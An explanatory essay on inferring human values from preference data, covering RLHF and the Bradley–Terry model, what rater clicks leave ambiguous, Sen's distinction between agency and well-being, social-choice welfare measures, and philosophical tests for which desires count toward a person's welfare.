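# Which preferences should count when inferring human values from preference data

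## What preference data record and what they leave out

Value learning means trying to infer what people want or value from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. It relies on preference data, which are records of people choosing, ranking or rating options. Many of these records now come from people who compare answers from AI systems. Suppose a rater sees a message from a stranger who wants to lose weight and asks how to get through a seven-day fast. Answer A gives a schedule for the week. The rater instead chooses answer B, which advises against the fast, suggests a slower change of diet and recommends talking to a doctor.

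The click may mean that the rater would want B in the stranger's place. It may mean that the rater thinks B is better for the stranger, about whom they know only two lines of text. Or the rater may believe that nobody should get a fasting schedule from a chatbot, however much they want one. The dataset records all three as B over A, but a developer has reason to treat them differently. The first is a fact about the rater's own taste for cautious advice, and it gives little reason to withhold A from a user with other tastes. The second is evidence about what is good for the stranger, and better evidence could overturn it. The third is a wish about how the system treats everyone else, and measurement can't settle whether that wish should bind them.

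### From behaviour to a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores situations, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches a person act, assumes that the person pursues some goal reasonably well, and searches for the reward function that would explain the behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) sets out the Bayesian version. It starts with a probability for each candidate utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Each observed choice then raises the probability of the functions under which that choice was close to the best available.

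Even in simple cases, different preferences can explain the same choice. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Only further information, such as that Ben hates anchovies, makes one explanation more likely than the other.

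Nobody can write down a reward function for a language model. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a game in which the position is the text so far and each move adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the end. Those rules are trivial, but scoring is hard because a piece of dietary advice doesn't end in a win or a loss as a game of Go does. Developers therefore learn the reward from people, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

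Reward modelling is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, but the two differ so much in practice that researchers often treat them as separate fields. One important difference here is that Ben is stocking his own kitchen, while an RLHF rater is often judging a reply that somebody else asked for and will have to live with, so the data can include wishes about other people from the start.

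### One comparison, one number

The usual route from clicks to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes as the backbone of reward modelling. For two answers *y* and *y′* to the same question, it gives the chance that a rater prefers *y* as

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(u(y) - u(y')\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(y) - u(y'))}}$$

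Here *u* is the utility of an answer and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal utilities give a probability of one half.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers about fasting and 75 choose B. For the model to match that share, the logistic function of the gap *u*(B) − *u*(A) must equal 0.75, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If *u*(A) is set to 0 by convention, *u*(B) is about 1.10. The comparison determines only the gap, because adding the same amount to both values would not change any prediction.

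Suppose, for simplicity, that the gap of 1.10 is the sum of what the raters want for themselves and what they want for other people. The two parts could be 0.80 and 0.30, or they could be −0.40 and 1.50. Under the first split, about 69 per cent of the raters would still pick B if they were choosing only for themselves. Under the second, about 60 per cent would pick the fasting schedule for themselves, but they choose B because they do not want others to have the schedule. In that case, a developer who read 1.10 as a measure of what the raters want for themselves would get the direction wrong. Ten thousand more comparisons of the same sort would make the estimate of 1.10 more precise but would not help determine the split.

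All utility functions have this limitation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that a utility function represents only that an option is preferable, not why. De Font-Reaulx illustrates this with Miriam, who gets a flu jab. A utility function can assign a high number to her being vaccinated and another to her being free of flu, but it cannot represent that she wants the first because of the second. De Font-Reaulx would replace the bare function with a network that links outcomes by cause and effect. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) make the criticism closest to the fasting case in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* They note that pairwise comparisons do not show why an annotator preferred an answer, and do not let annotators separate a personal preference from a view of the public good.

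A finer rating scale can record how much better a rater thought one answer was, but not whom they thought it was better for. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Lambert reports that training still reduced each rating to a binary signal, which discarded even the strength of the preference.

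### What the instructions ask of raters

Written instructions could in principle settle the motive by specifying which reading raters should adopt. The best-known public example is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its guidelines for the final evaluations contain all three readings. A helpful output follows the user's intention, and a harmless one avoids harm to people in general and to property, the environment and institutions. For borderline cases, the guiding question is "which output would you rather receive" from an assistant trying to help with the task.

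This is a sensible enough way to train a decent assistant, but it causes problems when someone treats the resulting scores as a measure of what the labellers value. The contractors also put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. One person with unchanged values could thus choose A in the first phase and B in the second. The researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of labellers, working for pay under particular instructions, and to their own preferences as the people who wrote those instructions. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect different values and some may come from people answering different questions, but we can't tell from the clicks how much comes from each. Lambert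 still lists it as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

Researchers can collect more than clicks. For *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt, then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. On newly written answers, scores built from those criteria matched a rater's preference a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So the criteria carry information about what people want an answer to contain, but they don't show whether people want it for themselves, for the user or for society. Someone who gives a high rating to "warn the user about the risks" could have any of the three in mind.

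### Choices that misreport preferences

A choice may also fail to reflect any preference the person would recognise. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human preferences, calls this the inversion problem and traces it to habit, fatigue, context and strategic behaviour. Its example is a smart pantry that records someone eating Doritos whenever they are available and infers that the person prefers them, when the person would rather eat better but gives in to temptation. Doctors' prescribing shifts over the working day as they tire, and a system that learned from all their decisions equally would treat the effects of fatigue as medical judgement. Raters' choices may shift in the same way by the end of a long session.

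Stanford's course slides *Whose Preferences?* state that P(B | M, C) ≠ P(B | M), meaning that the probability of a behaviour B depends on the context C as well as on the mental state M. For example, an academic who writes 800-word peer reviews may be more thorough than one who writes 400-word reviews, or may be a professor with a light teaching load while the other is a postdoc writing at midnight.

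Evans and colleagues build some of these distortions into the inference by modelling people who hold false beliefs, plan badly or overvalue the near future. People already make similar allowances for each other. When Evans and colleagues showed subjects the same choices, the subjects also explained them by systematic departures from the best course of action.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotations express no preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no stable opinion about. In experiments on two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Any smaller panel would reverse some close votes, but the inconsistency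 was also skewed in one direction, which random error would not explain.

Correcting such errors does not resolve the fasting case. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that consistency checks cannot catch an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative." By the same reasoning, these checks cannot catch a rested, well-informed rater who always answers on behalf of the public. That rater's preference is genuine, but how it relates to the rater's own life remains an open question.

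### Pertinent preferences and other-regarding ones

A preference is *pertinent* if satisfying it affects how well the holder's own life goes, and *non-pertinent* if it doesn't. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) repeats a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which you talk to a stranger on a train, come to want their illness cured, and never meet or hear of them again. Many people find it hard to believe that you are better off if the stranger is cured, even though your desire was sincere and was satisfied.

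Some theories draw no such line. The philosopher Sobel discusses a model on which preferences that stem from team spirit, patriotism or morality count as much toward a person's well-being as narrowly self-serving ones. Sobel objects that this model rules out clear-headed self-sacrifice. If whatever a well-informed person prefers is best for that person, nobody can knowingly give up their own good for a cause.

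A second distinction is between *self-regarding* preferences, which are about the holder's own outcomes, and *other-regarding* preferences, which are about other people's. Either kind can fall on either side of the first distinction, so a system that aims to promote someone's welfare can't simply keep the self-regarding preferences and drop the rest.

| | Pertinent | Non-pertinent |
|---|---|---|
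| **Self-regarding** | A wish to be free of back pain | A whim to have an even number of coins in one's pocket |
| **Other-regarding** | A parent's wish for a child's health (on many views) | A wish that a stranger from a train recovers, unknown to the person who wishes it |

The parent is the important case. A child's recovery brings the parent relief, which the parent also wants. But many people would say that the child's health is itself part of how well the parent's life is going, even before the parent hears the news. If they are right, a system that discarded every other-regarding preference would also discard some of the parent's welfare. The case of the coins is more contestable, because a strict believer in desire satisfaction would say that satisfying even this whim adds a little to the person's good. Philosophers have proposed several tests for pertinence, and the tests disagree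 about cases like these.

The rater who wants nobody to get a fasting schedule has an other-regarding preference. This preference is probably also non-pertinent for most raters, but it may be pertinent for a rater whose sister has an eating disorder.

"Pertinent" is not a settled term. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote of *external* preferences, meaning preferences about the goods or opportunities that other people receive. Stanford's textbook chapter contrasts *private* preferences with *nosy* ones, and its examples of nosy preferences range from not wanting others to see bomb-making instructions to wanting others to get fair treatment. The slides for the same course use "nosy" more narrowly, for preferences about other people's choices. Philosophers of welfare sometimes speak of *irrelevant* preferences, and they call the problem these raise for desire-based theories the *scope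 problem*. "External" and "nosy" classify preferences by what they are about, while "irrelevant" classifies them by what their satisfaction does for the holder. The parent's wish for a healthy child would therefore count as external and nosy, but on many views it would not count as irrelevant.

Anyone who builds a system on preference data has to decide which preferences should count and how to tell them apart. Settling one question can leave the other open. A developer may be certain that distaste for other people's diets should carry no weight but have no way to find it in click data. Even with a truthful record of the motive behind every click, a developer might not know whether to act on the wish that nobody gets the schedule. The two questions do constrain each other, however. A developer who wants to know how well each rater's life is going has to find out which wishes bear on that,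 while one who wants to know what rules the raters would accept for everybody most needs their wishes about other people.

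## Deciding what the inferred values are for

Whether a wish about other people should count depends on what a system will do with it. A system might use inferred values to predict what a person will do, to carry out the person's aims, to benefit the person, or to set a policy that many people must live under. Alignment researchers often don't specify which use they intend. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale observe that work in the field rarely addresses the difference between values and preferences explicitly, and that desires and intentions also appear as possible goals.

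Suppose a user called Ruth has £40,000 in savings and wants to give £20,000 to a charity that treats eye disease in a country she will never visit. She has thought about it for months, knows what else the money could do for her, and doesn't expect to hear about any particular patient. Her wish is other-regarding. Suppose most of it is also non-pertinent, meaning that a stranger's recovered sight doesn't improve her own life.

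### Predicting what she will do

A bank that wants to forecast Ruth's balance has to include her wish to give. If it dropped the wish as irrelevant to her welfare, its forecast would be wrong by £20,000. The bank also has to include things nobody would call values, such as her habit of putting off paperwork, which may delay the transfer by months. A forecaster has no reason to ask whether a preference is good for Ruth or whether she would endorse it.

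Ruth's motive matters to the bank only when circumstances change. If she gives because she wants the charity's patients treated, she may send her money elsewhere when she learns that a foundation has covered its whole budget, but if she gives because she likes being a donor, she may give anyway.

A function that predicts someone's choices can't be assumed to measure how well off that person is. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticized this assumption in *Rational fools* (1977). What he called "definitional egoism" treats every choice as a pursuit of the chooser's own interest, and requires only that the choices be internally consistent. Ruth consistently ranks giving above keeping, so by this definition the gift is in her interest, just as burning the money would be if she had wanted to do that.

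### Carrying out her aims

Now suppose Ruth tells an AI assistant to make the transfer. The assistant's job is to do what she is trying to do, so her wish counts in full. If it held back half the gift because the patients don't affect her welfare, it would be failing at that job.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point with two examples. In the first, someone who wants to be altruistic towards him can either give him a ticket for a luxury cruise or raise by 5 per cent the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia, which he will never see. He asks for the utopia and would be very annoyed to get the cruise. In the second, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob also mostly wants pleasure for Sally. A helper can give five units of pleasure to each of them or nine to Sally alone. A helper who thinks that welfare is pleasure will choose the even split, because it totals ten units,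 and will be the only one of the three who prefers it.

Carlsmith accepts, with some reluctance, that altruism includes the helper's own judgement about what is worth giving. A rule of satisfying as much preference as possible would eventually recommend causing suffering in a patch of desert if enough distant people badly wanted it, even though they would never see the place.

An assistant that serves Ruth's aims therefore needs limits on what it will do to other people, but pertinence can't be used to set them. Ruth's wish to cure strangers and a sadist's wish to hurt them may both have no effect on the holder's own life. The assistant should help Ruth and refuse the sadist because of how their wishes would affect the strangers.

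### Benefiting her

A regulator who wants to know whether a savings app leaves its customers better off has a different problem. The regulator has to decide whether Ruth's £20,000 gift counts as a gain to her, a loss, or neither, and her preference for making it doesn't settle the question.

Carlsmith explains the gap by comparing two pictures of the world. In the preference picture, each agent ranks possible worlds by what they would want on reflection. In the welfare picture, each person has a level in each world, which records how good that world is *for* them. Both pictures can be written as a column of numbers for each person, but Ruth's two columns would always agree only if she were entirely selfish. An observer needs to know what she would choose to fill in either column, but the welfare column also requires a notion of self-interest, to determine which of the things she would choose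 are part of her own good.

An account of people's preferences can work without the idea of what is good for them. Carlsmith imagines Clippy, an AI system that wants only paperclips. To deal with a human called Joe, Clippy mainly needs to know what Joe will pay for, trade for or fight for. It never has to consider what is good for Joe, and it might struggle to apply that idea even to itself. A value-learning system could likewise have an excellent model of everyone's preferences and no concept of benefiting anyone. More choice data would not supply that concept. It has to come from a theory of welfare, such as a desire theory that counts only some of a person's wants.

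In his 1985 lectures *The Standard of Living*, Sen offers terms for this. *Agency achievement* is success in whatever a person sets out to do. *Personal well-being* is narrower, because people have goals other than their own good. Someone who gives their life for a cause that then succeeds has achieved a great deal as an agent, without a corresponding achievement of well-being. The *standard of living* is narrower again and covers only the life that the person leads. To get from agency to well-being, Sen leaves out *commitments*, the things people do although they bring them no net benefit. He mentions donations to Oxfam for famine relief, which may not benefit the donor even indirectly. To get from well-being to the standard of living, he also leaves out *sympathies*, the ways in which other people's fortunes make someone better or worse off.

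A real gift will often mix these. Suppose losing £20,000 lowers Ruth's comfort and security by 8 units, and her pleasure at the thought of the patients adds 3. Her standard of living falls by 8 and her well-being by 5. If she still prefers to give, her commitment to the patients must weigh more than 5 in her decision. A system that inferred her well-being from her choice would record a gain when she had lost 5. If a corrupt official then steals the money and Ruth never finds out, her aim has failed completely, but her well-being is the same as if the money had reached the patients.

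In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen holds that agency and well-being are two perspectives on a person and that neither can subsume the other. A decent assistant probably needs both. It should send the money because that is Ruth's aim, but first point out how many months of rent she will have left, because her welfare matters too. It shouldn't justify the transfer by telling her that the gift is good for her.

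Removing commitments still doesn't leave a clean measure of welfare. *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that users might prefer flattery to truth, or rapid answers to real understanding. These preferences are about the user's own experience, but satisfying them may do the user no good. Agency has a similar weakness. Sen objected to happiness as a measure of the standard of living because social conditioning can make a poor, overworked and ill person content. *Agency goals, adaptation and capability sets* applies this objection to people's goals, using evidence from a British survey of the schooling and jobs that young people hoped for. If people adapt their goals to their circumstances, a careers assistant could faithfully serve a deprived teenager's low ambitions and count it as a success.

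### Setting a policy for many people

Suppose Ruth's bank considers sending 1 per cent of every customer's savings to overseas charities unless the customer opts out. Ruth is in favour. She was free to act on her wish about her own £20,000, but this wish concerns other people's money.

The bank could treat Ruth's support as part of her welfare, as a vote, or as a reason for others to consider. If it counts as part of her welfare, the bank counts the patients' interests twice, once for the patients themselves and once because Ruth cares about them. If it counts as a vote, it weighs as much as an opponent's vote, however little either of them has at stake. If it counts as a reason, its weight depends on whether it is a good reason, and much less on how many customers share it.

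*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly distinguishes between *welfare preferences*, which concern a person's own good, *all-things-considered preferences*, which include moral and social considerations, and *elicited preferences*, which are whatever a particular method collects. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. A developer who cares about immediate enjoyment can add up the answers. But the same people might think, all things considered, that such a model wrongs the writers, and the developer didn't ask them about that. There may even be a case for giving copyright holders a veto.

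So a policy may need the preferences that a measure of individual benefit has to leave out. But it needs them as judgements about what is right, which a survey about enjoyment won't collect.

### Standards for a social role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, proposes that each AI system should be aligned with standards that suit its social role, negotiated by the relevant stakeholders, rather than with preferences. The paper argues that RLHF already works somewhat like this. A rater who judges how harmless an answer is applies a standard, and the model learns an approximation of it. Preferences then serve as evidence about the standard.

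For a general-purpose system, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows for certain what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It understands that the user's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it may refuse to harm others. Ruth's assistant would check that her figures are right, perhaps ask what she would live on if she lost her job, and then send the money.

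A designer who knows the system's role will often know which use of the data applies, without first defending a theory of welfare. An assistant serves its user's aims, while a trustee who manages money for a ten-year-old serves the child's benefit and can't give half the money away just because the child asks.

The difficulty returns when people disagree about the standard. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Colin wants AI assistants to refuse to send large sums abroad. He loses nothing by Ruth's gift, but he hates the idea of it. If everyone with an opinion is a stakeholder, Colin is one, and the others have to decide how much weight to give his view. If only people whom the system affects are stakeholders, the others have to decide whether hating something is a way of being affected by it, which is very close to asking whether Colin's preference is pertinent.

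The same question comes up in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which suggests that when negotiations fail, each party can run its own system if the systems place minimal burdens on outsiders. Ruth's assistant places no burden on Colin if his distaste doesn't count, and possibly a large one if it does. The paper also suggests that a fair agreement should leave every party better off than they would be at a fair starting point. If getting his way about strangers' savings makes Colin better off, he can demand compensation for giving it up, and the stronger his feelings, the more he can ask for.

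Another option, which draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, looks more promising. The group would choose standards that nobody can reasonably reject, so the others can ask Colin for his grounds without having to measure how strongly he feels. They still have to decide which grounds are reasonable, so the question of which preferences count becomes part of the negotiation, where the people involved can at least see it and argue about it. In RLHF, by contrast, a developer's instructions to raters can settle much of that question before any user has a say.

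### Welfare as agreement with a person's choices

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to calculate how well a system serves each of many people who disagree. They describe every option by a list of features and estimate from person *n*'s own choices how much weight *n* gives to each feature. The weights form a list θₙ. For a pair of options *z*, the list α_z holds the differences between their features, so multiplying α_z by θₙ, feature by feature, and adding up gives how much more *n* likes the first option than the second. The welfare that *n* gets from a system with weights θ is

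$$U_n(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z^{\top}\theta_n\left(\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

E is the average over the choices the system will face. The σ term is the probability that the system picks the first option, and subtracting one half compares it with a coin toss. Suppose *n* prefers the first option by 2 units. This choice contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to *n*'s welfare if the system picks that option 90 per cent of the time, and −0.8 if it picks it 10 per cent of the time. A high score means that the system mostly decides as *n* would, especially where *n* has strong preferences.

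The formula summarises everything about the system that affects the scores in one list of numbers, the system's *impact*, which is the average of α_z times the bracketed term. Each person's welfare is their θₙ multiplied by that list. Finding the system with the highest total welfare is therefore a linear optimisation problem, even if the designer sets a minimum level of welfare for everyone.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to four existing datasets. In the table, accuracy means how often the estimated weights predicted choices the researchers had held back. The last column concerns a "random dictatorship", which in effect settles each question as a randomly drawn participant would. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under that rule, but its total is lower than the highest achievable one.

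| Data | Options | Who lives with the outcome | Accuracy | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients, one kidney | The patients | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Food charity | Two possible recipients of a donation | The recipients, perhaps some participants | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| LLM responses | Two answers | Whoever reads the answer, perhaps the rater | 74.5% | 26.0% |
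| Trolley problems | Two groups of characters | The characters | 60.1% | 41.8% |

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels. One of their main results is that, if the system meets the same mix of questions in use as in training, this has the same impact as random dictatorship, a rule that answers each question by copying the choice of a randomly drawn labeller. Whoever recruits the labellers has therefore already decided how much each kind of person counts. On the LLM responses, some of the 2,387 participants ended up with negative welfare, meaning worse than a coin toss, under RLHF, random dictatorship and even the system with the highest total welfare. A welfare floor protected them but lowered the average somewhat, and a small number of participants accounted for that drop.

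It is less clear that these numbers measure welfare. The kidney data come from people who chose which of two patients should get the one available kidney (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024). The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, obesity and expected years of life gained. In a related interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants imagined being community members of a hospital committee designing allocation rules. People in that position are supposed to set their own interests aside.

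A participant's θₙ may then be a view about which strangers deserve priority, and Uₙ rises when the system follows that view, even if the participant never hears about it. In Sen's terms this looks more like agency achievement than well-being, and even that may overstate it, since answering a survey about kidneys hardly makes their allocation one of a person's aims in life. The patients appear in the formula only as features, so if the system passes over a patient who then dies, total welfare falls only to the extent that the participants disapprove. A floor against "harm" would protect participants from having their views overruled too often, and it could do so by sending a kidney to a patient whom most of the other participants had ranked second. The trolley data have the same structure, with the characters on the road in place of the patients.

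The label can be defended. Participants might have pictured themselves on the waiting list or at the crossing. Some people may be worse off living under rules they find unjust. And on a theory that counts every satisfied desire as welfare, the label is correct by definition. The choices alone can't show how far these defences apply, and neither can a model's high accuracy in predicting those choices. Kidney participants reversed themselves on only 6.9 per cent of repeated questions, so their views were fairly consistent and a model could predict them well, but as Sen argued, consistency doesn't show whose interest a choice serves.

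Even the views are uncertain for the trolley problems. The estimates scored 1.005 on the held-back choices, using a measure that penalises confident mistakes and where lower is better. Answering fifty-fifty every time would have scored 0.69.

How θₙ is interpreted also matters for a constraint that Wojtowicz and colleagues call *public spirit*. This constraint lets a system make someone worse off in proportion to the social good this produces, with a parameter γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much loss people should tolerate. This makes sense if θₙ describes what people want for themselves. But if θₙ is already a view about the public good, there may be no personal loss to weigh against it, and the constraint only requires people who disagree with the majority to give way.

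Uₙ is still useful as a measure of agreement. A hospital that consults the public on its allocation rules would want to know whose opinions a proposed rule goes against, how often, and whether it does so on matters those people care about. A floor could then guarantee that no participant loses almost every time. The argument for such a floor would be that everyone deserves some say, which is a weaker claim than a patient's claim to treatment. Rules that discourage misreporting are valuable here too, because people can exaggerate their moral opinions as easily as their tastes.

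The algebra holds whatever θₙ stands for, so a hospital could also use it to calculate welfare in the ordinary sense. It would have to include the patients' welfare in the sum and get their weights from a different survey, one that asks them what a transplant or another year of dialysis would mean for their own lives.

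## Tests for whether a preference concerns the person's own life

A hospital that asks patients what a transplant would mean for their own lives must decide which parts of each answer are about that. One patient might say that a new kidney would free her from dialysis, let her son take a job abroad instead of nursing her, and save money that the health service could spend on someone else. Ending dialysis clearly makes her life go better. The saving seems not to affect how well her life goes, though she may sincerely want it. Her son's job is harder to classify. Philosophers have proposed several tests for sorting such preferences, mostly while trying to repair one theory of welfare.

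### The desire-satisfaction theory and its scope problem

The desire-satisfaction theory holds that someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, splits the simplest version into three claims. Getting something you want is good for you and failing to get it is bad for you, whatever the thing is. How good or bad depends only on how strongly you want it. The value of a life is the sum of all these gains and losses. With a relevance factor *r* added, so that the rival views are easier to compare, the sum is

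$$W = \sum_i r_i \, s_i \, v_i$$

Here *s* is the strength of a desire, *v* is 1 if the person gets what they desire and −1 if they don't, and *r* is 1 if the desire counts towards their welfare and 0 if it doesn't. Lukas sets every *r* to 1. Most other desire theorists think some should be 0 but disagree about which.

The desire theory counts a satisfied desire whether or not the person feels or knows that it is satisfied, and that is much of its appeal. Lukas retells an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel about a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. His wife and children actually despise him and his colleagues mock him behind his back, but they all hide it well enough that he never finds out. If welfare were only a matter of pleasant experience, his life would be excellent. Many people think something has gone badly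 wrong with it, and the desire theory can explain why simply, because he wanted real love and respect and got neither.

The unrestricted sum counts satisfied desires whether or not their satisfaction affects how the person feels, so it also counts Parfit's wish that the stranger from the train be cured, even though he never hears about the recovery. In his example, the disease is probably fatal and the wish is strong, so on the unrestricted sum the recovery improves his life by the full strength of that wish. Parfit finds this implausible, and most philosophers agree. The scope problem is to find a principled rule for *r* that excludes desires like this one and keeps the businessman's.

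Barrett separates the scope problem from the related problem of worthless desires, such as a consuming wish to count blades of grass, where people doubt that the thing is worth wanting at all. The scope problem arises even when the thing is well worth wanting, such as a stranger's recovery, and the only doubt is whether it benefits the person who wants it.

### Existing in the outcome

One way to exclude the desire about the stranger is to check whether the person is part of what they want. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, counts a desire only if what is desired could not logically be the case at a given time unless the person existed at that time. Parfit cannot eat a good meal tonight unless he exists tonight, so his desire for the meal counts. His desire for the stranger to recover does not, because that could happen whether or not Parfit is alive.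 The desire must also be a rational one that the person would have with full knowledge of the options.

Overvold arrived at this condition through the objection, which Sobel also raises, that such a theory leaves no room for self-sacrifice. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* reports his view that an act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, that the person must expect to lose by it, and that they must have had an alternative they correctly believed would serve their interests better. Overvold counts any motive as a want, including a sense of duty, so a voluntary act is always the one the person most wants. If informed wants settle what is good for people, a well-informed woman who gives up her career to nurse a neighbour has sacrificed nothing. *Mark Overvold's Contribution to Philosophy* (1991) calls this objection devastating. The existence test makes room for self-sacrifice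 by counting the woman's desire for a career towards her interest but excluding her desire for her neighbour's comfort.

Overvold expects other people's fortunes to enter a person's welfare through their effects on that person. If a child's illness would make a parent wretched, the parent also wants not to be wretched, and this preference passes the test because nobody can be wretched without existing.

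Even so, the test leaves out too much. Von Kriegstein's *Scales for Scope* (2018) gives the example of an author who wants readers to appreciate her books. Readers could do that after her death, so her desire fails the test, even if they come to love the books while she is alive to enjoy it. A defender could split her desire into one for appreciation during her life and one for appreciation afterwards, and count only the first. Von Kriegstein finds the split artificial. The split also treats an artist's hope for lasting readers the same as a wish that an even number of years should pass between one's death and the end of Western civilisation.

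The test also lets in too many desires. A man who wants to live in a universe with an even number of stars wants something that requires his existence, so his desire counts. Lukas makes a similar objection to Parfit's looser suggestion that only desires about one's own life count. If Parfit wants to live in a world where the stranger recovers, that desire is about his own life, so it counts too.

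Duty is a more serious difficulty than such wishes, which a defender might dismiss as verbal games. Barrett takes the example from the philosopher David Velleman. "I do my duty" cannot be true unless I exist. The test was designed to make self-sacrifice possible, yet it implies that someone who ruins themselves because they want above all to do their duty has acted in their own interest.

A case from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, which von Kriegstein endorses, suggests that no rule about the content of preferences, however refined, will work. Two people want to spend their lives travelling to poor villages to vaccinate children. One sees the success of their own life as depending on this goal. The other would rather be at home and goes because the children need it. They want the same thing, but only the first seems to gain by getting it. Some such pairs may actually want different things,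 since one person wants to take part in the work and the other only wants the children to have the vaccine. That explanation is less convincing if the reluctant volunteer believes that they personally ought to go and would feel they had failed if somebody else went instead.

### Finding out

Perhaps the stranger's recovery fails to benefit Parfit only because he never hears of it. The philosopher Wayne Sumner suggested that getting what one wants is good for a person only if the person is aware of getting it. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* distinguishes versions of this condition that require the person to know that the desire has been satisfied, to believe it with justification, or just to believe it. In one version that Heathwood has put forward, believing that the desire has been satisfied is enough, even if the belief is false.

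The awareness test fits many ordinary judgements better than the existence test. The author gains when she reads a good review. A football fan gains when he sees his team win, though the team could have won without him. The awareness test also rests on the plausible idea that an event doesn't seem worthwhile for someone who doesn't like it when it occurs. Richard Brandt's reply *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* states this idea and rejects the existence test as counterintuitive.

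The deceived businessman is the obvious counterexample. He can't tell real love from the imitation, so on Sumner's version he would gain nothing if his family really loved him. On Heathwood's version he already has everything he wants. Lukas points out that the family would then have no reason to feel guilty, at least about harming him. Joel Feinberg's example of Judy is an equally serious problem. She spends thirty years building up an institution, which collapses in disgrace a month before her death. Her friends hide the news, and she dies content. If what she doesn't know can't harm her, the collapse doesn't make her life worse.

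Brandt's own theory suggests a reply. It measures what an event is worth to someone by the gratification they get from it, counting only what they would still feel if they knew the relevant facts. The businessman's contentment doesn't count because he would lose it if he knew how his wife really felt, so real affection would leave him better off. This handles the case rather well, but it abandons the desire theory by making informed gratification the measure. A wish about events after one's death still counts for nothing, because the person is no longer there to be gratified.

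The awareness test has another weakness, which matters more for a system that serves generous people. It implies that nobody who learns that their sacrifice worked can have sacrificed much. Ruth's gift lowered her well-being by 5 units, even after counting her pleasure in it. Her commitment to the patients outweighed that loss, so we can assume it was worth 6 units. If the charity writes to tell her that the operations succeeded, she is now aware of getting what she wanted, and the test counts those 6 units toward her well-being. Her loss of 5 becomes a gain of 1, although the sum already included all the pleasure she takes in the gift.

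Barrett makes a similar point about the stranger. Even if you keep up your wish for years and hear of the recovery on the day it happens, the recovery doesn't seem to have made you better off. Von Kriegstein disagrees, and thinks someone who reads of the recovery in the local news and is mildly pleased has gained something. They can both be right if the person benefits from the pleasure rather than from the recovery itself.

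### Attraction and mere choice

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so whatever they freely choose is what they most wanted. In the sense Heathwood calls genuine attraction, people want something when it appeals to them and they look on it with some enthusiasm or pleasure. An example borrowed from Justin Gosling shows the difference. Someone who has worked at a desk all morning longs for a walk in the fresh air, but gets a note from an acquaintance in a deep depression and goes, with a sinking heart, to keep him company. The visitor wanted to make the visit in the behavioural sense, but was attracted only to the walk.

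Heathwood holds that only attraction bears on welfare. This changes *s* as well as *r*, because the strength of a desire now depends on how much the outcome appeals to the person, regardless of what they would choose or how much they would pay for it. A desire for an outcome that doesn't appeal to them at all adds nothing.

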